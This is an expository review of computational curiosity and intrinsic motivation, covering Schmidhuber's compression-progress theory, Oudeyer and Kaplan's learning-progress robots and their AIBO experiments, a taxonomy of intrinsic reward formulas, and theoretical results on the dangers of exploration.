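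The weakness is that each module measures novelty against its opponent's predictions. If both make the same wrong prediction, neither will bet against it, and they may never run the experiment that would correct it.

Schmidhuber reports that the modules went through several stages, building more complex skills from simpler ones, and that the bets could also help the system collect extrinsic reward faster. Unlike the earlier systems, this one took into account the computation that learning required, but he concedes that it did not guarantee optimal behaviour.

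### Compression progress

Schmidhuber meant compression progress to cover all of these systems as approximations. It starts from the agent's history, the complete record of its observations, actions and rewards. He wants the agent to store all of it, and he estimates that a human brain has room to do the same. If half of its 10¹⁴ synapses stored 6 bits each, the brain could record about 100,000 bits per second for a lifetime, roughly the rate of a film with reasonable resolution.

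A compressor is a program that can reproduce the history exactly from a shorter description. Any world model that predicts probabilities can serve as one, because there are codes that spend few bits on events the model expected and many on events it did not. The number of bits for an event is close to its surprisal. The length of the compressed history h under a model p is therefore about

C(p, h) = (bits to describe p) + (total surprisal of h under p).

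When learning turns an old model into a new one, the agent's reward is the number of bits saved:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Both models have to encode the same history. New observations usually make the description longer even when the model has improved, so comparing description lengths from different times would mostly measure how much data had been added.

The examples below each use a history of 1,000 binary digits. A learner with no knowledge gives every digit a probability of 1/2 and needs 1,000 bits to encode the history. Suppose the rule "0 and 1 alternate" takes 40 bits to state and the bias of a coin takes 10.

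| History | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating digits, rule unknown | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| Alternating digits, rule known | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Coin with 90% heads, bias unknown | 1,000 | 479 | 521 |
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Data that the agent already understands gives no reward, because the agent cannot compress it any further. An agent that stays in a dark room therefore soon stops getting reward.

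Random data gives no reward for a different reason. There are far fewer short descriptions than long sequences, so no compressor can shorten most sequences. Whatever compressor the agent uses, fewer than one random sequence in 500 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. Memorising doesn't help either. A model that stored all 1,000 tosses would predict them with a total surprisal of zero, but describing the model would take 1,000 bits. Squared error doesn't count the length of the model, so an agent that uses it to test models on old data could reward itself for memorising noise.

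Schmidhuber expected a good compressor to take a long time to improve, so he described a procedure in which the compressor and the controller run in parallel. While the controller acts, the compressor copies the history, measures how many bits it needs to encode it, trains on it, and measures again. It then sends the controller the number of bits saved as a reward. This reward may arrive long after the actions that produced the data, which makes it hard for the controller to work out which actions led to it.

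Schmidhuber points out that an agent can also earn this reward by finding a better description of data it already has. A mathematician who finds a shorter proof of an old theorem makes this kind of progress.

The ideal description of a history would be the shortest program that produces it, but no algorithm can find that program in general. Schmidhuber therefore measures progress relative to whatever compressor the agent has. He also proposes adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so that halving the time counts as much as saving one bit.

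### Beauty, art, science and jokes

Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to define beauty and interestingness. Among things an observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one that takes the fewest bits to encode, given what the observer already knows. (The formula in the 2008 paper mistakenly makes beauty proportional to the number of bits, but the 2010 version includes the missing minus sign.) Interestingness is the rate at which beauty increases as the observer learns, so a beautiful thing becomes boring once the observer has nothing more to learn from it.

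Schmidhuber's first example is faces. An observer who has seen many faces can store a typical face once and encode each new one by its differences from it. A face close to the typical one takes fewer bits to encode, so it should look more beautiful. He suggests that this explains why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day.

The best music for a listener has a pattern that the listener doesn't know yet but can pick up quickly. The listener should therefore avoid both a song heard ten times in a row and a piece in a completely unfamiliar style. Schmidhuber's theory doesn't need the ideal ratio of expected to unexpected elements that earlier theorists of aesthetics had looked for in the work itself, because the reward depends on how the listener's description of the work changes.

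In Schmidhuber's account, scientists do much the same as artists. Newton's law of gravity fits in a few symbols and shortens the description of countless falling objects, and Einstein's theory saves further bits by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery. The main difference is that a scientist states the new regularity formally, whereas someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say what became simpler.

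Schmidhuber's example of humour is a joke about the "Four Big F's" that drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The reader expects another word beginning with F, so the last word takes extra bits to encode. Once the reader sees how it fits with what came before, the description becomes a little shorter. He identifies this quick reduction with the fun of the joke. A random word in the same place would be just as unexpected but would not lead to a shorter description.

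### What would count against the theory

If the theory is right, no one should enjoy pure noise for its own sake, or go on enjoying something after learning all there is to learn from it. The second claim seems to conflict with ordinary experience, since people play favourite songs hundreds of times and children ask for the same story every night. Schmidhuber partly answers this by excluding pleasure that comes from external rewards, such as enjoying a song because it reminds someone of a first kiss. A defender could also say that the listener is still learning something. Both replies may be right in particular cases, but unless someone can measure the learning separately, these replies can explain away any counterexample.

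The definition of beauty avoids a counterexample in a similar way. It compares only things that the observer classes as comparable. Without that restriction, a blank canvas would be the most beautiful picture, because it takes fewer bits to encode than any painting. The theory doesn't say how observers form these classes.

The number of bits saved also seems a poor measure of how funny something is. Noticing that a cartoon keeps reusing the same background would save far more bits of raw video than the joke about the four F's, but hardly anyone finds it funnier. The relevant bits may instead be those in the viewer's own encoding, after the brain has discarded or summarised most of the image, but nobody knows this encoding well enough to count them.

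In Schmidhuber's theory, what an observer finds interesting depends on the observer's computing limits. This is reasonable, since a learner that only counts digits finds no pattern in π, while one that finds the rule can compress the digits into a short program. Schmidhuber similarly argues that Schönberg's twelve-tone music has limited popularity because most listeners have trouble finding its structure, and that people who have studied its principles tend to like it more. But predicting what a particular listener will enjoy requires knowing that listener's compressor and how it learns. If the only evidence about the compressor is what the listener enjoys, the explanation is circular. This problem doesn't arise with an artificial agent, because its designers can directly measure its compression in bits.

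In 2008 Schmidhuber called the evidence for his theory anecdotal. Some of it came from his own life, including the grin he noticed in the mirror whenever he made progress learning to juggle. He proposed a test in which people would try to predict sequences with hidden patterns and rate how rewarding they found it. Their ratings should peak when their predictions are improving fastest and drop to zero when the predictions become perfect or stop improving. The eye-movement results of Itti and Baldi were the closest thing to such a test at the time. They support the claim that information gain guides where people look, which is much narrower than a theory of art and humour.

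### Whether curiosity may kill the cat

All of this assumes that a better world model is worth having. Schmidhuber (2005) states this assumption explicitly in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* and sets aside the possibility that "curiosity may kill the cat". His 2006 and 2008 papers repeat the assumption.

Schmidhuber argues that agents with limited computing power and rare extrinsic rewards should have curiosity built in, so that they don't have to discover its value from scratch. In theory, an agent could work out for itself whether curiosity increases its reward in its environment. AIXI, a mathematical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, does this by considering every computable environment and choosing the actions with the highest expected reward, but it is impossible to compute. Built-in curiosity works if the environment is, in Schmidhuber's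 later phrase, "benign enough".

Curiosity can waste an agent's time. Storck and colleagues mention further experiments in which curiosity helped the agent collect extrinsic reward in one environment and slowed it down in another. They note that it is always possible to design an environment where curiosity slows the agent down. A more serious failure is harm that the agent can't undo. This was impossible in their test worlds because the agent could get from any state to any other.

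Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter examined a purely curious agent with unlimited computing power in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). The agent starts with a degree of belief in each of a set of possible environments, which in the most general case contains all computable ones. Its only reward is information gain about which environment is the true one, and it chooses actions to maximise the expected gain.

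For example, the agent might believe that a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, with equal probability. Its uncertainty is 1 bit, so it can gain at most 1 bit of information about the coin on average, however many times it tosses it. Once it sees a tail, it knows that the coin is fair and has no more reason to toss it.

Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent does not mistake noise for information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. It also avoids actions that it expects to lead into inescapable traps, where it would have little left to learn, so a purely curious agent has some reason to preserve itself.

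This protection is limited, because the agent values its survival only for the information it could still gain. Suppose it believes a lever has a 10% chance of destroying it and a 90% chance of opening a room that would give it 100 bits of information. Without the lever, it expects to gain another 20 bits. Pulling the lever gives an expected 90 bits, so the agent pulls it. The agent also ignores damage to anything else, unless that damage affects what it can learn later.

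Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved a harsher result for agents that seek extrinsic reward, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, it eventually behaves as well as is possible from its current situation. Such an agent must never stop exploring, because some untried sequence of actions might always lead to a much higher reward. If one of those sequences is fatal, the agent will eventually try it. Cohen and colleagues show that the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, assuming its true environment never offers prospects close to the maximum reward.

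The danger of simple random exploration adds up quickly. If an agent acts at random once in 1,000 steps, and one of its ten actions is fatal, its chance of surviving 100,000 steps is about one in 22,000.

The theorem shows that a designer can't have both a guarantee of finding the best behaviour everywhere and safety from irreversible mistakes. Many proofs in reinforcement learning avoid this conflict by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. The theorem does not apply to every curious agent. The knowledge-seeking agent has no guarantee of finding the highest reward, and an agent that loses interest in exploring may live longer as a result.

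Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, such as a human operator. It does this more often when it expects to gain more information from the mentor's actions. Because it does not test everything itself, it is guaranteed only to eventually do about as well as the mentor.

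## Robots that seek learning progress, 2003 to 2007

Schmidhuber and his colleagues mostly judged curious agents by how quickly they learned a model of a small artificial world. In the 2000s, Oudeyer and colleagues at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris instead asked how a robot could pass through stages of increasing complexity, as an infant does, when nobody has set it a task.

### Development without a task

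Infants learn to roll over, then to crawl and sit, and only then start learning to stand. Some roboticists had imitated this order by hand, giving a robot an easy version of a task and then harder ones. Each task needs its own reward function and series of graded exercises, and a robot that learns throughout its life might need thousands of them. Designers also find it hard to guess which exercises are easy for a robot, because its learning algorithm has biases that they don't share.

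Infants choose much of their practice themselves. Oudeyer and his colleagues at Sony noted that infants often prefer keys and magazines to the toy an adult has picked out. The group therefore looked for an intrinsic reward that would lead a robot to choose its own exercises, in a workable order. They claimed that no earlier system had gone through more than one stage of learning without a person stepping in or changing the surroundings.

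There is no obvious way to score a robot that has no task, so Oudeyer and colleagues tracked both its internal prediction errors and its outward behaviour. They then divided the behaviour into stages, much as the psychologist Jean Piaget had done with children. They concede that the complexity of behaviour always depends partly on the observer.

### Three groups of earlier systems

Most of the earlier systems had two learners, a world model and a second one that learned to predict the world model's errors. Oudeyer and colleagues sort these systems into three groups by how they used the predicted errors to choose actions.

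A robot that maximises error takes the action with the largest predicted error. This works well when everything can be learned and the noise is equally strong everywhere. In an ordinary room, the robot keeps running into a wall, and may damage itself, because the causes of the bounce are too complex for its world model or invisible to its sensors. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) gives a gentler example, in which a robot stares for hours at a television that shows only "snow".

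A robot that maximises progress over recent time compares its average error in the recent past with the average error it expects next, and takes the action it expects to reduce error the most. Kaplan and Oudeyer described one such system of their own in their 2003 paper *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*. In it, an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, developed visual skills from internal motivations alone. Its only activity was moving its head and learning to predict where bright points would appear. Falling error is a reasonable sign of learning when a robot has only one kind of activity.

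When a robot has several activities, its prediction error may fall only because it has switched from one to another. Suppose its error averages 0.6 when it tries to grip a ball and 0.1 when it looks at a bare wall. If it stops gripping and looks at the wall, its error falls by 0.5 although it has learned nothing. Practicing the grip for the same time might lower the gripping error by 0.02, so the false progress is 25 times as large. In the television example, the robot would repeatedly close and open its eyes, because the black image it sees when they are closed is perfectly predictable.

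The robot would not necessarily alternate forever between opening and closing its eyes, because these systems count a rise in error as negative reward. Opening the eyes therefore cancels the reward from closing them. A robot that considered only the next reward would close its eyes and keep them closed until something else, such as a random action, opened them. This is little better than alternating, and the same robot would also avoid going back to the ball, because the penalty for the jump in error from 0.1 to 0.6 would be far larger than the reward from a little practice.

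**Maximising progress over similar situations.** The remedy is to compare errors only within the same kind of activity. The 2004 paper put Schmidhuber's 1991 system in the second group, but the 2007 paper moved it to this one, which fits better because the system's confidence module estimated the error for each state and action. But its test world had separate, numbered states, so two situations were either identical or different. A real robot never receives exactly the same sensor readings twice. Schmidhuber expected a neural network to generalise from one situation to similar ones, but Oudeyer and colleagues doubted this would work in practice. Errors change quickly as a robot learns, and differently across situations, so the network might generalise an improvement in one situation to others where there was none.

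They also criticised a measure of progress that they attributed to the 1991 paper. It takes the error in a situation just before one experience and subtracts the error in the same situation just after it. The measure fails completely for a learner that memorises examples, because its error on any stored outcome is zero. Even with a slower learner, one experience is a small sample, so chance can easily distort the comparison. The criticism is only partly fair to the 1991 system, because its confidence module averaged over many errors, although each reward still came from one update of that average.

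### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

In 2004 Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, presented a method that lets the robot work out for itself which situations belong together. The version of 2007 repeats these steps:

1. The robot lists some possible actions. Since motor settings are continuous numbers, it can only consider a sample of them.
2. For each action, it finds the region that the action would fall into, given the current sensor readings. A region is a part of the space of all sensor readings and motor settings.
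3. It takes the action whose region has shown the most learning progress lately. With a fixed probability, typically 0.35, it acts at random instead.
4. The region's own predictor, which Oudeyer and Kaplan call an expert, predicts the next sensor readings. The robot observes the real ones and adds the squared error to the region's list.
5. The robot stores the whole experience as an example in that region. When a region has more than 250 examples, the robot splits it in two.

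The robot starts with one region, so all actions have the same expected progress and it in effect acts at random. In the experiments, each expert predicted by finding the most similar stored example and repeating its outcome. Separate experts prevent a robot from forgetting one activity while it learns another, which often happens with a single large network. They also make the method fast. Oudeyer and colleagues calculate that a robot with three million examples, about 34 days of experience, would need about 17 comparisons to find the right region and 250 more to find the nearest example.

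#### How a region splits

The robot cuts a region along one dimension, for instance the position of its head. It tries different dimensions and cutting points and takes the cut that makes this sum as small as possible:

n₁V₁ + n₂V₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples on the two sides and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the sensor readings that followed.

Suppose a region had six examples of the robot turning its head. The robot saw a toy at positions 0.6 and 0.8, but not at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.7. If a toy counts as 1 and no toy as 0, the number of examples times their variance is 1.33 before any cut. Cutting the region between 0.3 and 0.6 reduces the total for the two parts to 0.67. The next best cut reduces it to 0.8, so the robot cuts between 0.3 and 0.6.

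This rule separates examples with different average outcomes, but doesn't test whether the robot can learn anything from them. For example, one lever might light a lamp at random half the time, while another lights it only when the robot pulls hard. If half the pulls are hard, both levers light the lamp half the time, so a cut between them would not reduce the variance. The robot would first cut between hard and soft pulls. The levers' averages would then differ within each group, and a second round of cuts could separate them.

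#### How the robot measures progress

Let ⟨e⟩(t) be the average of a region's latest 26 errors, the current one and the 25 before it. Learning progress is the same average 15 visits earlier minus the average now:

L(t) = ⟨e⟩(t − 15) − ⟨e⟩(t).

Time is measured only in visits to that region. If a robot looks at the television, closes its eyes and looks again, it therefore compares its latest error on the snow with its earlier ones and finds no progress. When a region splits, both halves inherit the old list of errors, so the robot can estimate progress in each half immediately.

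The two averages share 11 errors, which cancel, so the difference between them is 15/26 of the difference between the average of the oldest 15 errors and the average of the newest 15.

Averaging removes most of the effect of chance. An expert that predicts a fair coin by repeating an old outcome has an error of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of 0.71, while that of L is about 0.11. The true progress is zero, but noise can still make L slightly positive. Since the robot seeks the highest L, it may briefly prefer the coin to an activity in which it is making slow but real progress. More tosses soon correct the estimate, but chance can raise it again later.

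#### A choice between two regions

Imagine a robot with two regions, one for turning its head and one for biting.

| Region | Average of oldest 15 errors | Average of newest 15 errors | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the head | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Biting | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The robot turns its head because its progress with head turns is 0.15 (15/26 of 0.26), five times its progress with biting. A robot that maximised error would bite instead. If the error for head turns then stays at 0.14, progress on them drops to zero within 26 more visits, and the robot switches to biting without anyone telling it that head turns are finished.

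Kaplan and Oudeyer extend the idea to four activities. The robot ignores one that it can already predict and one that is too difficult. It takes up the activity whose error falls fastest, and when that error levels off, it moves to the one whose error falls second fastest. They call a situation of maximal progress a "progress niche". A niche depends on the environment and on the robot's body, learning algorithm and existing knowledge. Each niche disappears as the robot learns.

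The method cannot distinguish noise from an activity whose error stays flat for a long time before falling. The robot also updates its estimate for a region only when it goes there, so if it leaves too early, only a random action or a lack of progress everywhere else can bring it back.

### The robot with three sounds

The first detailed test used a simulated robot with two wheels, in a room with a toy. For each action, the robot set the speed of both wheels and the pitch of a sound, a number between 0 and 1. It had to predict its distance from the toy, and the toy reacted to the sound in one of three ways:

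| Pitch | What the toy did | What the robot could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | Moved at random | Nothing |
| Middle third | Stopped | How its wheel speeds changed the distance |
| Highest third | Jumped to the robot | That the distance was always about zero |

The robot started with no information that pitch mattered more than wheel speed, or that there were three zones. For the first 250 actions it produced all pitches equally often. It then concentrated on the easy sounds that made the toy jump, and later on the complex ones that stopped the toy. It never settled on the random zone.

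The record of the robot's regions shows why. The first split, after 250 actions, separated the easy sounds from the other two kinds. (The paper gives the cut as 0.35, but that value lies between the random and complex zones, which doesn't fit this description.) The error in the easy region fell sharply, so the robot stayed there. In the other region the error was rising, and a robot that followed progress alone would have kept away. But random actions continued to add examples, and after about 320 actions the region split into a complex and a random part. The error then began to fall in the complex part, while in the random part it rose and levelled off. When the robot stopped making progress on the easy sounds, it moved to the complex ones and started varying its wheel speeds.

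Oudeyer and colleagues compared this robot with one that acted at random and one that chose the action with the largest expected error. Every 100 actions, they paused learning and tested each robot only on complex sounds, using examples from a separate run. At first the random robot learned fastest, because a third of its actions fell in the complex zone while the curious robot was still exploring the easy zone. In a typical run, the curious robot turned to the complex sounds after about 3,000 actions and soon overtook the random robot.

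Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot's error levelled off after 4,583 actions on average, about 2.6 times faster than the random robot's, which took 11,980. The curious robot's final error was also slightly lower, at about 0.09 against 0.096.

More time in the complex zone doesn't seem to explain the curious robot's whole gain. The random robot spent a third of its actions there, so it needed roughly 4,000 complex examples. If the typical run is a fair guide, the curious robot levelled off about 1,600 actions after it turned to that zone. It must have collected a few hundred complex examples by chance before then, but its total is still only about half of the random robot's. Splitting the complex zone by wheel speed and following progress within it probably helped as well.

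The robot that maximised error did worst in the typical run, because it spent its time in situations with nothing to learn. Schmidhuber's 1991 experiment had left out this comparison, which supports rewarding progress rather than error. But the evidence is weaker than for the comparison with random action, because the paper gives no averages over repeated runs for the error-maximising robot. The size of the gap would also depend on how much of the world is noise, which was a third in this experiment. In a world without noise, maximising error might have done well.

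### The Playground Experiment

The simulated robot made only one change of interest, from easy sounds to complex ones. To look for longer sequences, Oudeyer and colleagues put an AIBO on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot couldn't walk, but it had three ready-made movements, or motor primitives:

- turning the head, with one number for the horizontal angle and one for the vertical angle
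- bashing with a front leg, with one number for strength and one for angle
- crouching and biting in the direction of its gaze, with one number for depth

The robot could combine a head turn with either of the other two movements. Its three binary sensors detected whether it saw a toy, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. After each action, which took about a second, the robot tried to predict all three readings.

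Random actions rarely achieve anything here. To register a successful bash, the robot has to hit the hanging toy and look at it, because the sensor that detects swinging is in its head. To bite successfully, it has to face the other toy and crouch to a suitable depth. The robot starts with no information about these connections.

#### The order of its interests

Oudeyer and colleagues plotted how often the robot used each movement, where it looked, and how often it succeeded. The curves for a random robot would have been almost flat. The curious robot's had clear peaks, periods in which it concentrated on one activity. After an initial phase of random behaviour, one run went as follows:

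| Peak | Main activity | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | Just looking | All around |
| B | Biting | No particular target |
| C | Bashing | No particular target |
| D | Just looking | Around one of the toys |
| E and F | Biting | The toy it could bite |
| G | Bashing | The toy it could bash |

The robot took up the movements in order of complexity, starting with looking, which is set by two numbers, then biting, which is set by three, and then bashing, which is set by four. It also used each movement without regard to the toys before directing it at the right one. In an earlier run that Oudeyer and colleagues described in 2004, the robot for some periods directed the right movement at the right toy 30 times as often as a robot acting at random would have.

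These successes were a by-product of the reward. The robot received no reward for biting a toy in itself, and if it had been able to predict the result of every bite from the start, it would have had no reason to continue.

#### Two hundred simulated runs

A run with the real robot took most of a day, too long to repeat enough times for statistics. The researchers therefore recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model to reproduce the sensor readings, and let the curious program explore that model 200 times. They counted the peaks automatically and found an average of 9.67 per run.

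| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Full sequence: looking first, then both biting and bashing without the right target before with it | 34% |
| The same sequence without the requirement to look first | 53% |
| Biting without the right target before biting with it | 93% |
| Bashing without the right target before bashing with it | 57% |
| A focus on biting before a focus on bashing | 92% |
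| A period of systematic successful biting | 100% |
| A period of systematic successful bashing | 78% |

Oudeyer and colleagues consider 34% high, given how many orders of peaks are possible. They stress that the regularities are only statistical. In one unusual run, the robot focused on bashing before biting, and in another it was bashing the right toy before it had concentrated on anything else. They compare this variety with that of infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit.

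The 34% is hard to judge without knowing what robots with other kinds of curiosity would do on the same mat. A random robot would produce almost no peaks, but a robot that maximised error might well produce some, and the paper doesn't report such a test. Parts of the sequence are also easy to explain without learning progress. Most directions on the mat contain no toy, so almost any explorer will bite at the air before it bites a toy. The preference for biting over bashing is stronger evidence for learning progress, because it fits the prediction that a robot will first take up whatever it can learn faster. But biting and bashing also involved different toys and sensors, so the number of motor settings may not explain the preference.

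All 200 runs used a model of the same mat with the same toys, so they show how much the sequence varies by chance but not whether it would appear in a different environment. The mat also had nothing like the random zone of the first experiment. The robot's swing sensor sometimes reacted to people walking past, but this added little noise.

#### A second robot on the mat

In a later version, the AIBO could also make sounds, and the researchers added a second robot, the "adult", programmed to imitate those sounds under certain conditions. In a typical run that Kaplan and Oudeyer describe, the AIBO began with random movements, then concentrated in turn on biting, looking around, barking in all directions, biting again and bashing. Next it found the right toys for biting and bashing. Finally it turned to the adult and concentrated on making sounds that the adult would imitate.

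The AIBO paid attention to the adult robot, as it did to the toys, because it was getting better at predicting what would happen there. Nobody had programmed it to be interested in social contact. Unlike in the first experiment, biting came before looking, which is a reason not to treat any one run as the natural course of development.

#### From robots to infants

Oudeyer and colleagues suggest that a drive for learning progress could also explain some of infants' behavior in their first year. In the second month, infants repeatedly kick their legs and wave their arms, and their own bodies are easier to learn to predict than other people. Once their progress in predicting their bodies slows, other people would become more rewarding, especially since parents make their responses regular to help the child. From about five months, the same drive could lead infants to objects.

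This account fits the known order of events, but the researchers constructed it after the fact and didn't test it on infants. They say that their system is not a model of human development, and that a progress drive could be only one of several motives. The robots do show that a single, unchanging reward can produce a succession of different interests. So we can't conclude, just from seeing a child move from one activity to another, that a separate drive or stage of maturation causes each change.

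### What the designers built in

The robots had no task, but their designers had made several choices that kept the problem small.

The AIBO didn't have to learn how to bite or swing a leg. An automatic mechanism controlled the leg's individual motors, and the robot chose only the strength and angle. It therefore progressed from looking to bashing by finding uses for skills it already had. A robot that had to discover biting from separate motor commands would have had to explore a much larger space of possible actions, most of which would have produced nothing of interest.

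The researchers attached black-and-white tags to the toys so that the robot could recognise them, and reduced all its perception to three binary signals. In doing so, they decided in advance that toys, bites and swings were worth predicting. Using only three signals also made progress easy to compare across activities, because the squared error for an action could be at most 3. With a raw camera image of 10,000 black-or-white pixels, the error could reach 10,000, and a small improvement in predicting the background could outweigh everything the robot learned about biting. Oudeyer and colleagues describe comparing progress across different kinds of representation as an unsolved problem.

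**An environment without memory.** After each action, the robot waited until the toys had returned to their resting state, for example until a toy it had bashed stopped swinging, so no action could change the result of a later one. Oudeyer and colleagues chose this to make the mat learnable within a day, and it also made the 200 simulated runs possible. But most of what a child learns to do with objects, such as opening a box to take out a toy, depends on the order of actions.

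The robot chose each action only for the learning progress it expected from that action. This was harmless on the mat, where every activity was one action away, but elsewhere it could be a serious limitation. Suppose a robot makes progress of 0.02 per action where it is, and a toy five steps away across the room would offer 0.2 per action. If both rates stayed constant, over 20 actions the robot would gain 0.4 by staying and 3 by crossing the room. A robot that looks only one step ahead stays where it is, because the first step across the room brings no progress.

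Oudeyer and colleagues note that their reward would also work with Q-learning, which takes distant rewards into account. They left Q-learning out because they wanted to study the measure of progress without the complications of a particular learning method. Q-learning would also have brought back the 1991 system's problem that a reward may be gone by the time the robot has learned how to reach it. Later robots also chose their own goals.

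## Oudeyer and Kaplan's classification beside Schmidhuber's theory, 2007 to 2013

By 2007, researchers had built robots that sought out errors, progress, rare events or familiar ones, and they called nearly all of these drives intrinsic motivation. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) sorted the drives into families by the formula for each drive's reward, because they found psychologists' accounts too vague to program and sometimes inconsistent. Schmidhuber thought that a reward for improving a model of the world covered nearly all of these drives, so most of the variety was unnecessary.

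### Internal but not intrinsic

An internal reward arises inside the agent, while an external one comes from outside, for example from a parent. Engineers often used "intrinsic" to mean "internal". Oudeyer and Kaplan's 2008 restatement, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, distinguishes the two terms with the example of a child doing homework. If the child wants to avoid punishment, the motivation is external and extrinsic. If the child enjoys the maths problems as if they were a video game, it is internal and intrinsic. If the child works hard in the hope of getting a dream job, the motivation is internal but extrinsic, because the homework serves a separate purpose.

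A robot's reward for a full battery is also internal yet extrinsic, because the robot measures the charge in its own body but the reward depends on what the reading means. Oudeyer and Kaplan call a reward intrinsic if it depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever the signals stand for. They took this criterion from Berlyne, who had grouped novelty, surprise and complexity as "collative" properties, meaning that they depend on such comparisons. If an engineer swapped the wires from the battery gauge and the thermometer, a reward for prediction error would work as before, but the reward for a full battery would become a reward for heat.

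### Rewards for knowledge

The knowledge-based family compares what happens with what the robot knew or expected. Let e be the distance between the predicted event and the actual one, and let C, C₁ and C₂ be constants. The main members are:

| What the robot seeks | Reward |
|---|---|
| Error | C × e |
| Intermediate novelty | C₁ × exp(−C₂(e − e*)²), where e* is the ideal error |
| Learning progress | earlier average of e minus recent average of e, in the same region |
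| Familiarity | C / e |

Oudeyer and Kaplan list the formulas without discussing the behaviour they would produce, but an example makes it clear. A robot can look at a blank wall, where its error is 0.1, or play with a new toy, where its error has just fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. It can also watch a coin, whose sides count as 0 and 1. The best prediction is 0.5, so the error is always 0.5. Finally, there is a television with 100 pixels, each black or white at random. Every pixel is off by 0.5, so the distance is √(100 × 0.25) = 5. With C and C₁ set to 1, C₂ to 10 and the ideal error to 0.5, the rewards are:

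| What the robot seeks | Wall | Toy | Coin | Television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | **5** |
| Intermediate novelty | 0.20 | 0.90 | **1** | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | **0.2** | 0 | 0 |
| Familiarity | **10** | 2.5 | 2 | 0.2 |

The robot goes to a different place under each formula. If the ideal error were lowered to 0.4, the robot that seeks intermediate novelty would prefer the toy at first, but once its error on the toy had fallen to 0.2, it would prefer the coin again. Oudeyer and Kaplan object that an engineer has to guess the ideal error, which learning progress does not require, and that one value is unlikely to suit every part of the robot's experience.

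A reward for familiar situations will not usually make a robot explore, and the robot that receives it stares at the wall. Oudeyer and Kaplan count this reward as intrinsic because it depends on comparing a prediction with the outcome. Their category of intrinsic motivation is therefore broader than curiosity.

Some members of the family use probabilities instead of a single prediction. One rewards rare events with C × (1 − P), where P is the estimated probability of the event. Another, which Oudeyer and Kaplan call information gain, rewards a decrease in the entropy of the robot's estimates. This differs from the KL divergence that Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used in 1995. If a robot estimates a 99% chance that a lamp will light and then learns that the chance is only 50%, the entropy of its estimate rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. The robot has corrected a serious mistake, but its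 reward is −0.92 bits. With KL divergence, the reward would be 2.33 bits.

Oudeyer and Kaplan also include empowerment, the largest amount of information an agent could pass to its own later observations through its actions. In the middle of a room, a robot with four possible moves can reach four distinguishable places, so its empowerment for one step is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave it where it is, so there are only three outcomes and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. A robot rewarded for empowerment therefore prefers the middle. Schmidhuber pointed out in his 2010 overview that this reward assumes a good world model instead of encouraging the agent to build one. He also suggested that it might favour random inputs, but static that the robot's actions don't affect gives zero reward, because the actions pass no information through it.

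### Rewards for competence

In the competence-based family, a robot sets itself a goal, tries to reach it within a time limit, and measures the distance d between the goal and the result. It decides at two levels, first choosing the goal and then the actions that might achieve it. It receives a reward only at the end of the attempt.

A robot that seeks incompetence gets C × d, so it picks the goals at which it does worst. One that seeks competence progress gets

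r = C × (d on earlier attempts − d on recent attempts),

with each d averaged over several attempts at the same goal. Suppose a robot arm always comes within 1 cm of a nearby toy, has improved from 20 cm to 12 cm on a toy further away, and always stops 150 cm short of a ceiling lamp. Seeking incompetence makes it reach for the lamp forever. An impossible goal traps this robot much as static traps one that seeks error. The robot that seeks competence progress practises with the more distant toy, because only there has its performance improved.

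Oudeyer and Kaplan offered this reward as a model of Csikszentmihalyi's flow that has no thresholds for when a task is too easy or too hard. They noted that such rewards had hardly been explored. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) later worked in the other direction in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, using formal models from AI to make the psychological theory of that need more precise.

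### Rewards for patterns in the present

Morphological rewards depend on how the robot's signals relate to one another at the moment, regardless of what it has learned. Oudeyer and Kaplan's example is synchronicity. For two channels X and Y, such as a touch sensor and a microphone, they start from the normalised distance

D = [H(X | Y) + H(Y | X)] / H(X, Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left about X when Y is known, and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about both together. The reward is proportional to 1/D, added up over all pairs of channels.

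If the channels are unrelated and each is on half the time, D is 1. If they agree 90% of the time, D falls to about 0.64 and the reward rises by 57%. With perfect agreement, D is zero and the reward becomes infinite, so a working system would need to cap the reward. A robot with this reward might discover that hitting a drum produces touch and sound together. It might also keep hitting the drum indefinitely, because the reward does not fall as the robot learns.

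### What the classification leaves out

All of these formulas take the robot's signals as given. The AIBO on the play mat, for instance, depended on signals that its designers had chosen. In the commentary *How do we approach intrinsic motivation computationally* (2008), Cornelius Weber contrasts theories of sensory learning with reinforcement learning. The sensory theories explain how a system learns useful features from raw data, for example by describing each image with only a few active units, but don't relate this to behaviour. Reinforcement learning explains behaviour but relies on high-level descriptions that it can't extract from raw data. Weber proposes adding the objectives of unsupervised learning to the classification.

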